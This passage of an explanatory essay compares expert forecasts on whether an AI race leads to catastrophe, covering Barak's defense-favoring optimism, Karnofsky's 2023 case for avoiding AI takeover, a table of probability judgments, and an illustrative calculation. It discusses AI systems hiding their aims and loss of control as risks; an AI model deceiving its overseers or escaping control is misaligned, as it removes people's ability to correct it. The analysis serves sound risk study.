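In the most hopeful ending, several companies and countries develop powerful AI without a catastrophe. Barak makes a careful case for something like this, starting from the idea that most AI will belong to people who want to prevent harm.

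Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, although attackers may benefit sooner because they often adopt new tools faster. Software companies now neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and customers would rather have new features. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can provide both. A small hospital that can't afford to pay people to watch its network day and night could use AI agents instead.

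He believes this could be true in other areas if responsible people had far more computing power than criminals. Selling the best models widely would also help, since millions of users would find faults that might go unnoticed in a secret project. Journalists, courts and ordinary citizens could use the same models to keep watch on the government. As long as several companies sold them, no single company could decide who had access.

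Barak thinks it more likely than not that 2030 and the years after will be very good for humanity, but he still wants governments to pass new laws against AI surveillance, improve protection from biological weapons and strengthen the social safety net. He is willing to consider a pause if governments can verify it. He defends competition between companies, with rules aimed at specific dangers.

Barnett and Scher are much more doubtful that good defenses would be enough. A biological weapon may be far easier to make than to stop, and a threat of retaliation won't deter a terrorist who is willing to die. The defenses would also have to work against every kind of weapon. If there were ten kinds and each defense had an independent 95 percent chance of holding, there would be only about a 60 percent chance that all ten held. Barak says he is less sure about biology than about computer security.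 He wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and governments to prepare vaccines and protective equipment.

Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and philanthropist, argued in 2023 that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He thought it possible that the first AI systems with roughly human ability would be easy to align. Developers might only need to train them carefully enough that they rarely benefited from deceiving anyone. Cautious companies could then use many copies of these systems to do safety research and protect against dangerous AI. If safe AIs greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, people might keep control even as AI became much more capable.

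Karnofsky also thought alignment might be extremely hard, and he didn't consider a real chance of survival good enough. He acknowledged that his circumstances may have influenced his optimism, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. His argument also depends on careful developers becoming strong enough to slow or stop reckless ones, for example through safety standards. An AI race could prevent this if it always put the most reckless company in front.

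### Which disagreements are about the race

The probabilities people give for these endings are personal judgments, and they rest on different conditions:

| Who and when | Judgment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo, 2026** | Loss of control is more likely than not | The present race continues |
| **Kokotajlo, 2026** | About a 15% chance of total catastrophe | The US–China deal in *AI 2040* takes effect |
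| **Barak, July 2026** | A very good future is more likely than not | None stated |
| **Karnofsky, 2023** | A real chance of avoiding a takeover | Hardly any growth in the field of AI safety |

Kokotajlo's two statements suggest he blames the race for much of the danger, although "total catastrophe" and "loss of control" aren't quite the same. He and his co-authors put the chance of something like their deal at only 5 to 20 percent. Greenblatt's estimates, discussed earlier, also fall sharply when governments cooperate.

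People can give very different forecasts even if they agree completely about what the race does. Suppose Anna and Ben both believe the following, with invented numbers:

| | Risk without a race | Risk with a race |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is easy to align** | 5% | 10% |
| **AI is hard to align** | 60% | 90% |

Anna thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is hard to align, and Ben thinks there is an 80 percent chance. Anna therefore puts the risk with the race at 26 percent, and Ben puts it at 74 percent. Without the race, the risk would be 10 percentage points lower by Anna's estimate and 25 points lower by Ben's.

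Barak and Kokotajlo differ in much the same way as Anna and Ben. Barak accepts that competition can make companies cut corners. He is more hopeful mainly because he expects AI to misbehave in ways that other AI can catch, whereas Kokotajlo expects it to hide its aims. Karnofsky's hope also comes from his uncertainty about alignment. He is hopeful even though he thinks AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months.

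Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Barnett and Scher that rushing to superintelligence would probably end in disaster, but are more confident that states can deter each other. Rendall and colleagues disagree with advocates of racing about what China intends to do.

Different evidence would help with each kind of dispute. We would learn more about alignment if researchers caught an AI hiding its aims, or found reliable ways to rule this out. To predict whether deterrence would work, we would need to know how quickly one government could discover another's secret AI project, and whether it would then be willing to attack.
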